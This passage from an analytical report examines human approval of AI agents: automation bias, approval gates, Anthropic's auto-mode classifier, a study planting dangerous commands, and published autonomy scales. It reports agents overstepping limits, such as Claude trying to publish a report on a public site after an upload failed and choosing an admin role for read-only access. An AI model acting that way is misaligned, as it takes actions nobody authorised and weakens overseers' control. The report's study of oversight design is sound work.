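In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner at a large law firm used ChatGPT to find citations and added them to draft motions without checking them. The colleagues whose names appeared on the motions did not check the citations either. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar.

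Several people had a chance to catch the error, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked. The colleagues also received the citations as a partner's work rather than a model's output. An organisation that relies on review therefore needs to mark which parts of a document a model wrote, and keep those marks as the document passes between people.

### What improves review

Reviewing fewer drafts is the most obvious improvement because it gives reviewers more time for each one. The evidence comes mainly from research on time and workload rather than from experiments that varied the number of drafts. In a study by Cao and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, people with less time for their final decision followed the AI's suggestion more closely, though the effect was weaker in a task that required spatial reasoning. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the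 pathology experts give up correct judgments more often, but when they did, their errors were larger.

A company can reduce the number of drafts a person has to review by openly choosing which ones to leave unreviewed. If the clerk has time for ten proper checks a day, Build D could send the ten riskiest drafts for approval, such as large payments and those to new bank accounts. The company would then give the other thirty standing approval and check a sample afterwards. Those thirty payments would lose their individual human check, but at thirty seconds each, that check was little more than a formality. The same choice arises when a person approves an agent's commands one by one.

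A company can keep all the drafts and direct the reviewer's attention to the doubtful ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgments of three other language models. The group that saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

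The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. A study of face matching, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no advantage in telling people how accurate the AI was, which suggests that the warnings on individual cases may have mattered more. But a reviewer may stop reading anything marked green, and the models that produce the colours can overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the draft.

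An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing drafts that contain deliberate errors in with the real ones. If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the review probably misses a good share of real errors of the same kind. The payment system must recognise the planted drafts and refuse to execute them, or any that the clerk approves will send real money to the wrong account.

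Planted errors may also make people more careful, but this is less certain. In the face-matching study, participants' responses became biased when mismatches were rarer. Planting errors makes bad cases more common, which might counteract that bias, but the study did not test this. An experiment by Nourani and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, suggests a similar benefit. People who saw an AI system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what the system could do. Too many planted errors could therefore lead a clerk to reject good drafts.

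It also helps to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, with 80 and 160 participants, people assessed whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach along with other designs that force people to think before they accept advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more effort.

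Changing whether the person or the AI answers first does not prevent every error. Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders among radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made the doctors more likely to follow wrong answers. When the doctors answered first, some clung to their initial judgment after the AI disagreed, while others became too trusting after it agreed. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, but they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

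Recording a judgment first also takes most of the time the draft was supposed to save. In Build D, a full version would have the clerk enter the supplier, amount and account number from the original documents before seeing the model's draft, which is nearly the job the clerk had before. The company could reserve this for payments that would be hard to recover, and have the clerk enter only the account number for the rest. The software would then compare the clerk's entry with the model's and hold the payment if they differed.

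## Agentic workflows: the model chooses and carries out the steps

In Build D, the model's work ends with a draft, and the payment waits for a clerk. In an agentic workflow, software carries out each step the model proposes and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. One request can lead to dozens of steps, so the company has to decide which, if any, should wait for a person's approval.

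### The loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as simply a language model that uses tools repeatedly and takes each result into account.

Suppose a supplier writes to Build A's inbox to ask why invoice 2207 is still unpaid. The program that runs the agent sends the model this message, its instructions and a list of the tools it can use. To answer the supplier, the model first writes a short plan to find the invoice and compare it with the purchase order. It then writes a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details) to search for invoice 2207. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The invoice has no order number, so the model's next tool call is an email asking the supplier for it.

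The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The model can act on the database or the mail server only by writing requests, which ordinary software carries out. That software can also refuse a request or hold it until a person approves or rejects it, so a company can put an approval gate there.

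Because the model receives the result of each step, it can try something else when one fails. It can also build on a mistake, and Anthropic warns that errors can compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, but a mistake is hard to notice when the results look normal. For example, if Build A picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, every later lookup succeeds and returns plausible data about the wrong company.

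### Fixed paths and chosen paths

Anthropic's guide, published in December 2024, divides "agentic systems" built with language models into workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order in which models and tools run, and agents, in which the model directs the process itself. What this report has so far called an agentic workflow is an agent in Anthropic's terms, and Build D is a workflow.

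Anthropic describes several patterns for workflows. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and code can check the results between calls. In routing, a model classifies a request, for example as a refund or a technical question, and code sends it down the matching path. In orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a task into parts and hands them to other models. Anthropic counts this as a workflow, but the boundary with agents is less clear because the model decides what the parts are.

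The company could turn Build A into a workflow in which a model would sort incoming messages into types, such as payment queries and address changes, and code would run a fixed series of steps for each type. Engineers could then list and test every possible sequence of steps, which they cannot do for an agent. But the rebuilt system could still send the same emails and edit the same records without human approval.

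Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. It notes that agents cost more to run and reserves them for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. By that advice, much of Build A's work might not need an agent. Matching invoices follows a known sequence, unlike sorting out a supplier's confused complaint.

### Where a gate can go

At the earliest approval gate, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and a person approves the list before any of them run. This takes only one decision, and the person can judge whether the agent has understood the task. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen any results, so a plan such as "Find the invoice, resolve any discrepancy and pay" doesn't include the amount or how the agent will resolve a discrepancy. The agent can also depart from the approved plan unless software compares each later step with it.

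An approval gate on every tool call shows the person the exact step, such as the text of an email or the amount of a payment. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, long came close to this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the default settings required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The article acknowledges that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. The person also sees each step with little context, and a long task has many steps to approve.

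To reduce interruptions, a company can put gates only on consequential calls. Code can identify these by tool, amount or destination, such as payments over $5,000 or emails to addresses outside the company. Someone has to list them in advance, and every call left off the list has standing approval. Build A's list contains only payments above $5,000. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, names payments, deletions and external communications as high-stakes operations that need oversight. By that standard, Build A should also have a gate on its emails to suppliers.

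An approval gate on the final commit lets the agent finish its work before a person reviews it. Programmers already work this way, making changes in a separate copy of the code and submitting them as a pull request, which a colleague can review before the changes enter the shared version. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Nuro, a customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests ready for review in the morning. The reviewer sees the whole result, though there may be a lot to read. This approach works only if the agent can do everything before the commit without outside effects. Build A often can't, because it has to email a supplier for a missing order number before a clerk reviews the payment.

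The agent can also stop and ask the user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, looked at why Claude Code paused. In 35% of pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the model may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. If the model doesn't ask, the action goes ahead, so these pauses are useful but don't replace a required approval step.

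Wherever the approval gate is, the designer has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In Cloudflare's example, the software checks an expense claim, then waits up to seven days for a person's decision. If nobody answers by then, the process stops with an error and the claim remains unpaid. Further sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after a day. The software saves its place while it waits, so it can wait months for an answer without keeping an agent running.

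Cloudflare distinguishes between approval gates that the developer of an outside tool builds in and those that the application's developer adds. A company that connects its agent to a new tool should find out which developer, if either, has provided one.

### How harmless steps add up

Gates on individual steps can miss the combined effect of several steps. Suppose Harlow Ltd, which sells boxes to the company, emails to ask why its latest order was so small. Build A reads Harlow's record and finds a note saying that the purchasing department has moved half the order to a competitor that charges $3.10 a box, compared with Harlow's $3.40. It then sends Harlow a polite and accurate reply explaining this, including the competitor's price, which the company had promised to keep confidential.

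The finance manager had let Build A read supplier records so it could match invoices, and send emails so suppliers would get quick answers. Build A used both permissions to tell one supplier another's price, which nobody had approved. Sending the email was the only step that affected anything outside the system, and the email looked like hundreds of others that week.

Whether a gate would have helped depends on where the company put it:

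| Place of the gate | What the clerk sees | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Check Harlow's record and explain the smaller order" | The clerk approves, since the plan does not mention a price |
| Every tool call | The lookup, then the full email | The clerk can stop the email, but only by reading it and knowing that the price is confidential |
| Payments above $5,000 | Nothing | The email goes out |
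| The final commit | The finished email | The clerk has the same chance as with a gate on every call, with fewer interruptions beforehand |
| A pause that the agent requests | A question, if the model treats the price as sensitive | The result depends on the model's judgment |

A better rule would take the earlier steps into account. For example, the software could hold every outgoing email in a task for approval once the agent has read a confidential field. The company could also remove the purchasing notes from the records the agent can read, since the agent does not need them to match invoices.

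Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Code. Uploading a file to a team's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public site is a leak, so the company changed Claude Code's automatic check to consider the destination. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed. Retrying a failed upload is normally sensible, but Claude's next attempt was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

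### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's February 2026 study is a rare attempt to measure human involvement across many agents in use. It draws on data from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the data, so Claude classified each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer.

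The 73% probably overstates human involvement, and it does not measure approval, because "in the loop in some way" covers much more than approving a specific action. When Anthropic's staff checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. A transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't steering the agent, for instance when an agent moderates a user's comment. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound, though it acknowledges that the figure could also miss people who review the work later, outside the data Claude could see.

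The share with human involvement was lower for difficult work, at 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring the harder tasks.

The 0.8% figure needs just as much care. In a sample of nearly a million calls, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions, though some may have been simulated, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish real use from tests. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo an edit. An agent that runs an accounts inbox sends emails all day, so a far larger share of its actions would be irreversible. Anthropic also had to judge each API call by itself because it couldn't reliably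 link calls into sessions. It would have classified Build A's lookup and its email to Harlow separately, without measuring their combined effect.

The figures for Claude Code have a firmer basis because Anthropic runs the product and can follow whole sessions. Anthropic used records of interactive sessions from accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

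More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The records also don't show whether someone who didn't interrupt was watching. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

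Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people's ability to monitor agents and intervene matters more. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument has some merit for software, which programmers can test before release. According to the study, software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. The argument is weaker for Build A, because a clerk who watches its emails go out can intervene only after a supplier has received them.

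### What people approve when an agent asks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced a change to Claude Code's default settings, it put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that even an attentive user would approve, but it points out that users rejected 39% of plans. This suggests that the same people exercise judgment when they have something substantial to read. It doesn't show that they are good at finding dangers in plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command to list files gives them little to disagree with.

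To learn whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

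Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, a classifier that decides whether to let a command run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. It let through 6 that testers refused.

Based on those numbers, requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped an estimated 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The other 110 would have passed. The true result might be worse, because people may check a command less carefully when they know software has already checked it, an instance of the automation bias described earlier.

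Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length. This is the best evidence here for asking people less often, but it also shows the limits of doing so, because even near the start of a session, about five in six testers approved a command that should have alarmed them.

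The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and published it to support a change in its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted prompt, so the decline was measured by comparing different people at different points, not by following the same people as they tired. If testers who rushed were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, they would make up a larger share of the later results, and that would explain some of the decline.

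The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete because it doesn't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. A check that blocked every command would score 100% on this test but be useless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked command. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

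Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. It had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Because the comparison covered only flagged sessions, these percentages don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

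Many users had already stopped approving each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that approved certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a common language such as Python, and Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that still reached a person.

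### From a person's approval to an automatic check

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, an article for the news site 9to5Mac, that Claude Code's default changed on 14 August 2026. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, in which the classifier decides whether a command can run, unless the user had already set a different default. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through the API or cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month.

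The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to let commands bypass the classifier, such as one that allows every Python program.

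In a 22 October update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week. Its published evidence comes only from Claude Code. Programmers can often undo a coding agent's actions, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to apps used for other kinds of work.

When a classifier lets a command run, no person has approved that command, so the classifier's decision does not count as approval before execution. The user gives standing approval to whatever the classifier lets through, and may give it just by leaving the default unchanged. This may well be safer than a prompt that people approve without reading. But if a company's policy promises that an employee approves every command, the company breaks that promise by running an agent in auto mode, even if the agent causes fewer accidents.

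The change also means people check on Claude less often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Teams that review finished pull requests now approve the final commit instead of each command. Teams without such a review may be consulted only when Claude or the classifier raises a question.

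Anthropic does not claim that the classifier removes all risk. It still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, since most testers overlooked a plainly dangerous command.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

The company can set Build A's $5,000 limit in two ways. It can write in the agent's instructions, "Ask a clerk before you pay more than $5,000." This limit is only stated, and it works as long as the model applies the instruction correctly every time. The company can instead enforce the limit by setting up the payment system to reject any larger payment made with the agent's credentials, the digital keys that identify it, unless a clerk has approved that payment. The model can still request an $8,000 payment by mistake,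 but the system will reject it without a clerk's approval.

On an ordinary day, both versions of Build A would ask the clerk about the $8,000 payment, and both would fit the same description in a policy document. They differ only when the model misreads the instruction, loses track of it during a long task or gives more weight to finishing the job than to following it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to the company's head of safety systems in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

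Withholding credentials is the most dependable way to enforce a limit because it does not rely on the agent's judgment or on anyone's attention. If Build A has no credentials for changing suppliers' bank details, it cannot change them, whatever its instructions or a supplier's email may say. It has to ask a person, who can make the change or grant access. In Anthropic's February study, 12% of the pauses that Claude Code initiated were requests for missing credentials or access.

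A person who grants access often approves more than they realise. A key provided to correct one supplier's bank account may work for every supplier and remain valid for months, so a single decision becomes standing approval. Anthropic describes another case of its own, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Limiting access to one supplier for one hour would keep the approval close to what the person meant.

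Permission rules in the agent's own software can also enforce limits, but users need to know which settings override them. Anthropic's documentation describes a series of checks that Claude Code applies to each tool call, including the current permission mode and the rules that allow certain calls. Users can also write deny rules, which block particular tools in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. The protection for certain sensitive files is weaker because Claude Code, which normally never approves changes to them automatically, can do so in the mode that skips prompts.

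The automatic check combines features of both kinds of limit. The agent cannot choose to ignore it, but the check must recognise a dangerous command before it can block one, and it missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Even there, it must correctly identify the destination and the data, which is much harder than comparing a payment amount with $5,000.

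Enforced limits also stop legitimate work. Claude Code offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents its tools from doing damage outside it. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious to maintain, since users have to configure each new capability. An accounts department has the same problem when the only clerk who can approve large payments is on holiday. Staff may then ask for broader access to get the work done, and they may keep it after the clerk returns.

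The company doesn't have to enforce every limit. If it instructs Build A to write politely and the model sends a curt email, little harm follows, so a stated limit is enough. A payment to the wrong bank account may be impossible to recover, so the company should rely on withholding credentials for that limit.

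## Published scales of autonomy and where they place human approval

Build A needs a clerk's approval for an $8,000 payment but not for an email, so calling it an "agent" leaves out much of what a manager needs to know. Since the 1970s, researchers have used numbered scales to describe such arrangements more precisely. The older scales cover machines in general, and several recent ones cover AI agents. Few scales of either kind make it easy to tell which actions need no human approval.

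### Ten levels, from no help to no human

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) credits them with the first scale of automation levels. The scale's commonly used wording comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

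At level 1, the computer offers no help. From level 2 to level 4, it goes from offering a complete set of options to suggesting a single one. The next three levels, as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces them, are the important ones for approval:

- **Level 5:** the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
- **Level 6:** it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
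- **Level 7:** it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".

At level 8 the computer informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 is an approval gate and level 6 is a veto period. Level 7 allows review after execution but doesn't ensure it, because a person can receive a message and not read it, as Knight's staff did with 97 emails. From level 7 upwards, every action runs without approval, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out.

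A system that gives the user limited time to answer a proposal can be at level 5 or level 6, depending on what happens if the user doesn't answer. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes one such system, which helps people sort documents into topics. It proposes merging or splitting a group of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks to accept.

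The same review found only five of the ten levels in the systems it covered. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the person. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary describes a similar pattern in air traffic control, where support tools at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear. Level 5 is the highest level at which the system cannot act without the controller's approval.

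The scale has no level for standing approval, because its levels describe what happens around each action, not whether someone with authority approved the rule beforehand. Build R pays a matching invoice at level 7 if it notifies the clerk, or at level 8 if it only keeps a log the clerk can consult. It would be at the same level even if a programmer had set the $5,000 limit without asking anyone.

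### One system at several levels

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage.

In Build D, the model reads the invoice and works out what to pay without the clerk, who takes part only from the third stage. "Level 5" therefore describes the last two stages but not the first two, which are highly automated.

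*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) argues that well-judged trust matters more for the last two stages than for the first two. A person must choose whether to comply with the machine's proposal when the decision is automated, and whether to rely on the machine when the action is automated. Too much trust is dangerous in either case if the machine is wrong. In Build D, however, the clerk can't separate trust in the proposal from trust in the machine's reading of the invoice unless the original is also on the screen.

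*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the ten-level scale more broadly, calling it "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. It proposes measuring automation and human control separately and aiming for high levels of both. Build A would come closer to this if it did all its own searching and drafting but needed a clerk's approval before sending each email.

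### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

To show this, they take one example agent through all five levels and change only the user's role. The agent keeps the same model and computer, and the same tools for browsing the web, running code, writing documents and operating other programs. The user makes the same request each time, for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

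At L1, the user is an operator who plans and directs the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. At L2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent divide the work and do it in parallel, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work at any time.

At L3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, asking for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. At L4, the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when it gets stuck, needs a password or other credential, or reaches a consequential action. At L5, the user is an observer and can read the activity log and shut the agent down, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

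Both L1 and L4 involve human approval, but an L1 agent needs the user's request or approval for every action, while an L4 agent needs approval only for consequential ones. A company that tells its auditor "our agents require human approval" could therefore be describing either level.

The levels in between are less clear about approval. Feng and colleagues do not list approval of consequential actions among the controls that L2 and L3 must have. However, they write that agents at lower levels also turn to the user over the obstacles that stop an L4 agent, including the need for sign-off. An L3 agent should therefore ask before making a large payment, even though the list of required controls does not say so.

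L4 also depends on identifying the consequential actions. If users don't specify them in advance, the agent has to recognise them, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. They also warn that users may approve actions without thinking. In their example, an L4 agent that can earn money and needs only a simple approval poses similar risks to an L5 agent that can earn money.

Their definition of "user" is also a problem because it covers whoever makes the initial request, including another AI system. One agent could therefore approve another agent's actions at L4 without any person involved. In Build A, the initial request often comes from a supplier, who should not approve the company's payments.

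Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt tasks alone. If it completed too few, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeded.

This test partly measures competence, which the scale is supposed to keep separate from autonomy. A clumsy agent with no approval gates could fail alone and succeed only with a user's advice, which would suggest L3, even though it could send a bad email without anyone's approval.

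### Adding what the system can change

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five roles and adds a second scale, agency, for what a system can read and change. At agency L1, a model works only from the material it receives. At L2, it can also use safe internal tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At L3, it can read outside sources but not alter them. At L4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a pending record. At L5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing.

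Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Requiring a clerk's approval can prevent a bad transfer, but once $3,000 has been sent, it is equally hard to recover whether a clerk approved the transfer or Build A sent it alone.

Combining the two scales distinguishes systems that a single scale would group together. An agent that updates official records only when a person triggers each step has high agency and low autonomy. One that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard has low agency and high autonomy. Safin and Balta consider both workable even under strict rules. They see the greatest barriers for an agent high in both, such as one that completes contract filings without human approval. These judgments are qualitative, and Safin and Balta acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice.

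One of their worked examples shows why it matters whether an action counts as reversible. A public-sector organisation uses an agent to classify incoming documents, summarise them and email each one to the responsible department. The designers could have required an expert to confirm every email, but they left out this step as the classifier became more accurate. Now only low-confidence items go to an expert, and the agent sends the rest at autonomy L5.

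Safin and Balta rate these emails as reversible, partly because recipients can correct a mistake. This is reasonable for most post sent to the wrong department, although a misdirected document might still expose personal data. It is not reasonable for Build A's email to Harlow, because Harlow would still know a competitor's price after any correction. Anthropic's study of agents in use, by contrast, gave emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action. All these cases involve the same tool but differ in who receives the email and what it contains.

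In their other example, an AI agent turns the written criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules, and no person signs off on each rule. Software then uses the rules to match applicants with programmes. Applicants can correct the system's description of their project before the search, and they make their own judgment when eligibility is unclear. But if the agent misreads a criterion, the error could affect every applicant whose case seems clear. People approved only the process that produces these rules, whereas a finance manager approved Build R's rule itself.

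Safin and Balta also suggest design tactics for moving a system to a different autonomy or agency level.

### Separating ability from permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. It compares an agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still has to ask first.

The capability rating runs from C1, for a tool that recognises patterns, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. It sets an upper limit on the allowed level of autonomy, from A1 to A5. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

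At A1, an agent carries out a limited task when a person calls on it. At A2, it only gives advice, and people carry out every action. At A3, it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. At A4, people set goals and constraints but do not approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. At A5, people set only the policies within which the agent makes and carries out its own decisions.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. It could operate at A4 but is allowed only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, using sources such as field reports. It could operate at A3 but stays at A2, partly because a wrong choice of equipment size is irreversible once the equipment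 is down a well.

The order of A1 and A2 makes more sense as a ranking of how much thinking people hand over than of how much freedom the agent has to act. An A1 agent does small jobs on request, while an A2 agent influences decisions but carries out no tasks. A manager who wants to prevent unapproved payments would therefore be safer with A2, the higher level. At A1, a clerk's request to "pay invoice 2207" approves a specific payment only if the clerk knows the amount and the account it will go to.

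A3 is harder to interpret because it allows an action if a person approves it, if it is reversible, or if some measure is in place to limit the harm. One system at A3 might therefore wait for approval before every action, while another might make hundreds of reversible changes a day without it.

Zheng and colleagues warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. They count a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. They also describe the data platform's repairs as reversible, but warn that a repair without oversight could silently lower data quality. Someone would have to notice the problem before reversing the repair.

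### What runs unapproved at each level

The table below shows what can happen at each level without a person approving the specific action. It assumes that the user in the agent scales is a person.

| Scale | Level | What runs without specific approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–5 | Nothing |
| | 6 | Any action that nobody vetoes in time |
| | 7–10 | Everything |
| Feng and colleagues | L1, operator | Nothing, except steps within a task the user requests |
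| | L2, collaborator | The agent's share of the work, unless the user takes over |
| | L3, consultant | Most steps between consultations |
| | L4, approver | Everything except consequential actions |
| | L5, observer | Everything, unless the user shuts the agent down |
| Safin and Balta, autonomy | L1, operator | Steps within the subtask that a person commands |
| | L2, collaborator | The agent's contributions to shared work |
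| | L3, consultant | Steps between points where the person confirms the direction |
| | L4, approver | Everything except consequential actions |
| | L5, observer | Everything, unless a person intervenes |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed level | A1 | Steps within a task that a person requests |
| | A2 | Nothing, because the agent only advises |
| | A3 | Actions that are reversible or have measures to limit harm |
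| | A4 | Everything within the goals and constraints that people set |
| | A5 | Everything within the policies that people authorise |

Safin and Balta's agency levels are not in the table because they describe which actions are possible, not who approves them.

A level number means little unless its scale is named. At level 4 of the ten-level scale, the computer only makes a suggestion. At L4 in Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent acts but asks a person before any consequential action. At ExxonMobil's A4, an agent may take even irreversible actions without asking. A contract for "a level 4 system" could therefore allow the system to take no actions or nearly any action.

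Scales that share the name "observer" for L5 also differ in what the observer can do. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's work. Safin and Balta's observer can intervene, and so might be able to cancel one payment while the others continue.

### Where the three everyday labels fall

The three builds show how the everyday labels map onto these scales. Build A has two rows because only some of its actions require approval.

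| | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-based: Build R paying a matching invoice | 7 or 8 | No place, but closest to L5 | Autonomy L5, agency L5 | Limited to A1, but behaves more like A5 |
| AI-assisted: Build D | 5 | L1 or L4 | Autonomy L4, agency L4 | A2 or A3 |
| Agentic: Build A paying more than $5,000 | 5 | L4 | Autonomy L4, agency L5 | A3 |
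| Agentic: Build A's emails, record edits and smaller payments | 7 or 8 | L4 if the company considers them minor, otherwise L5 | Autonomy L5, agency L4 or L5 | A4, or A3 if reversible |

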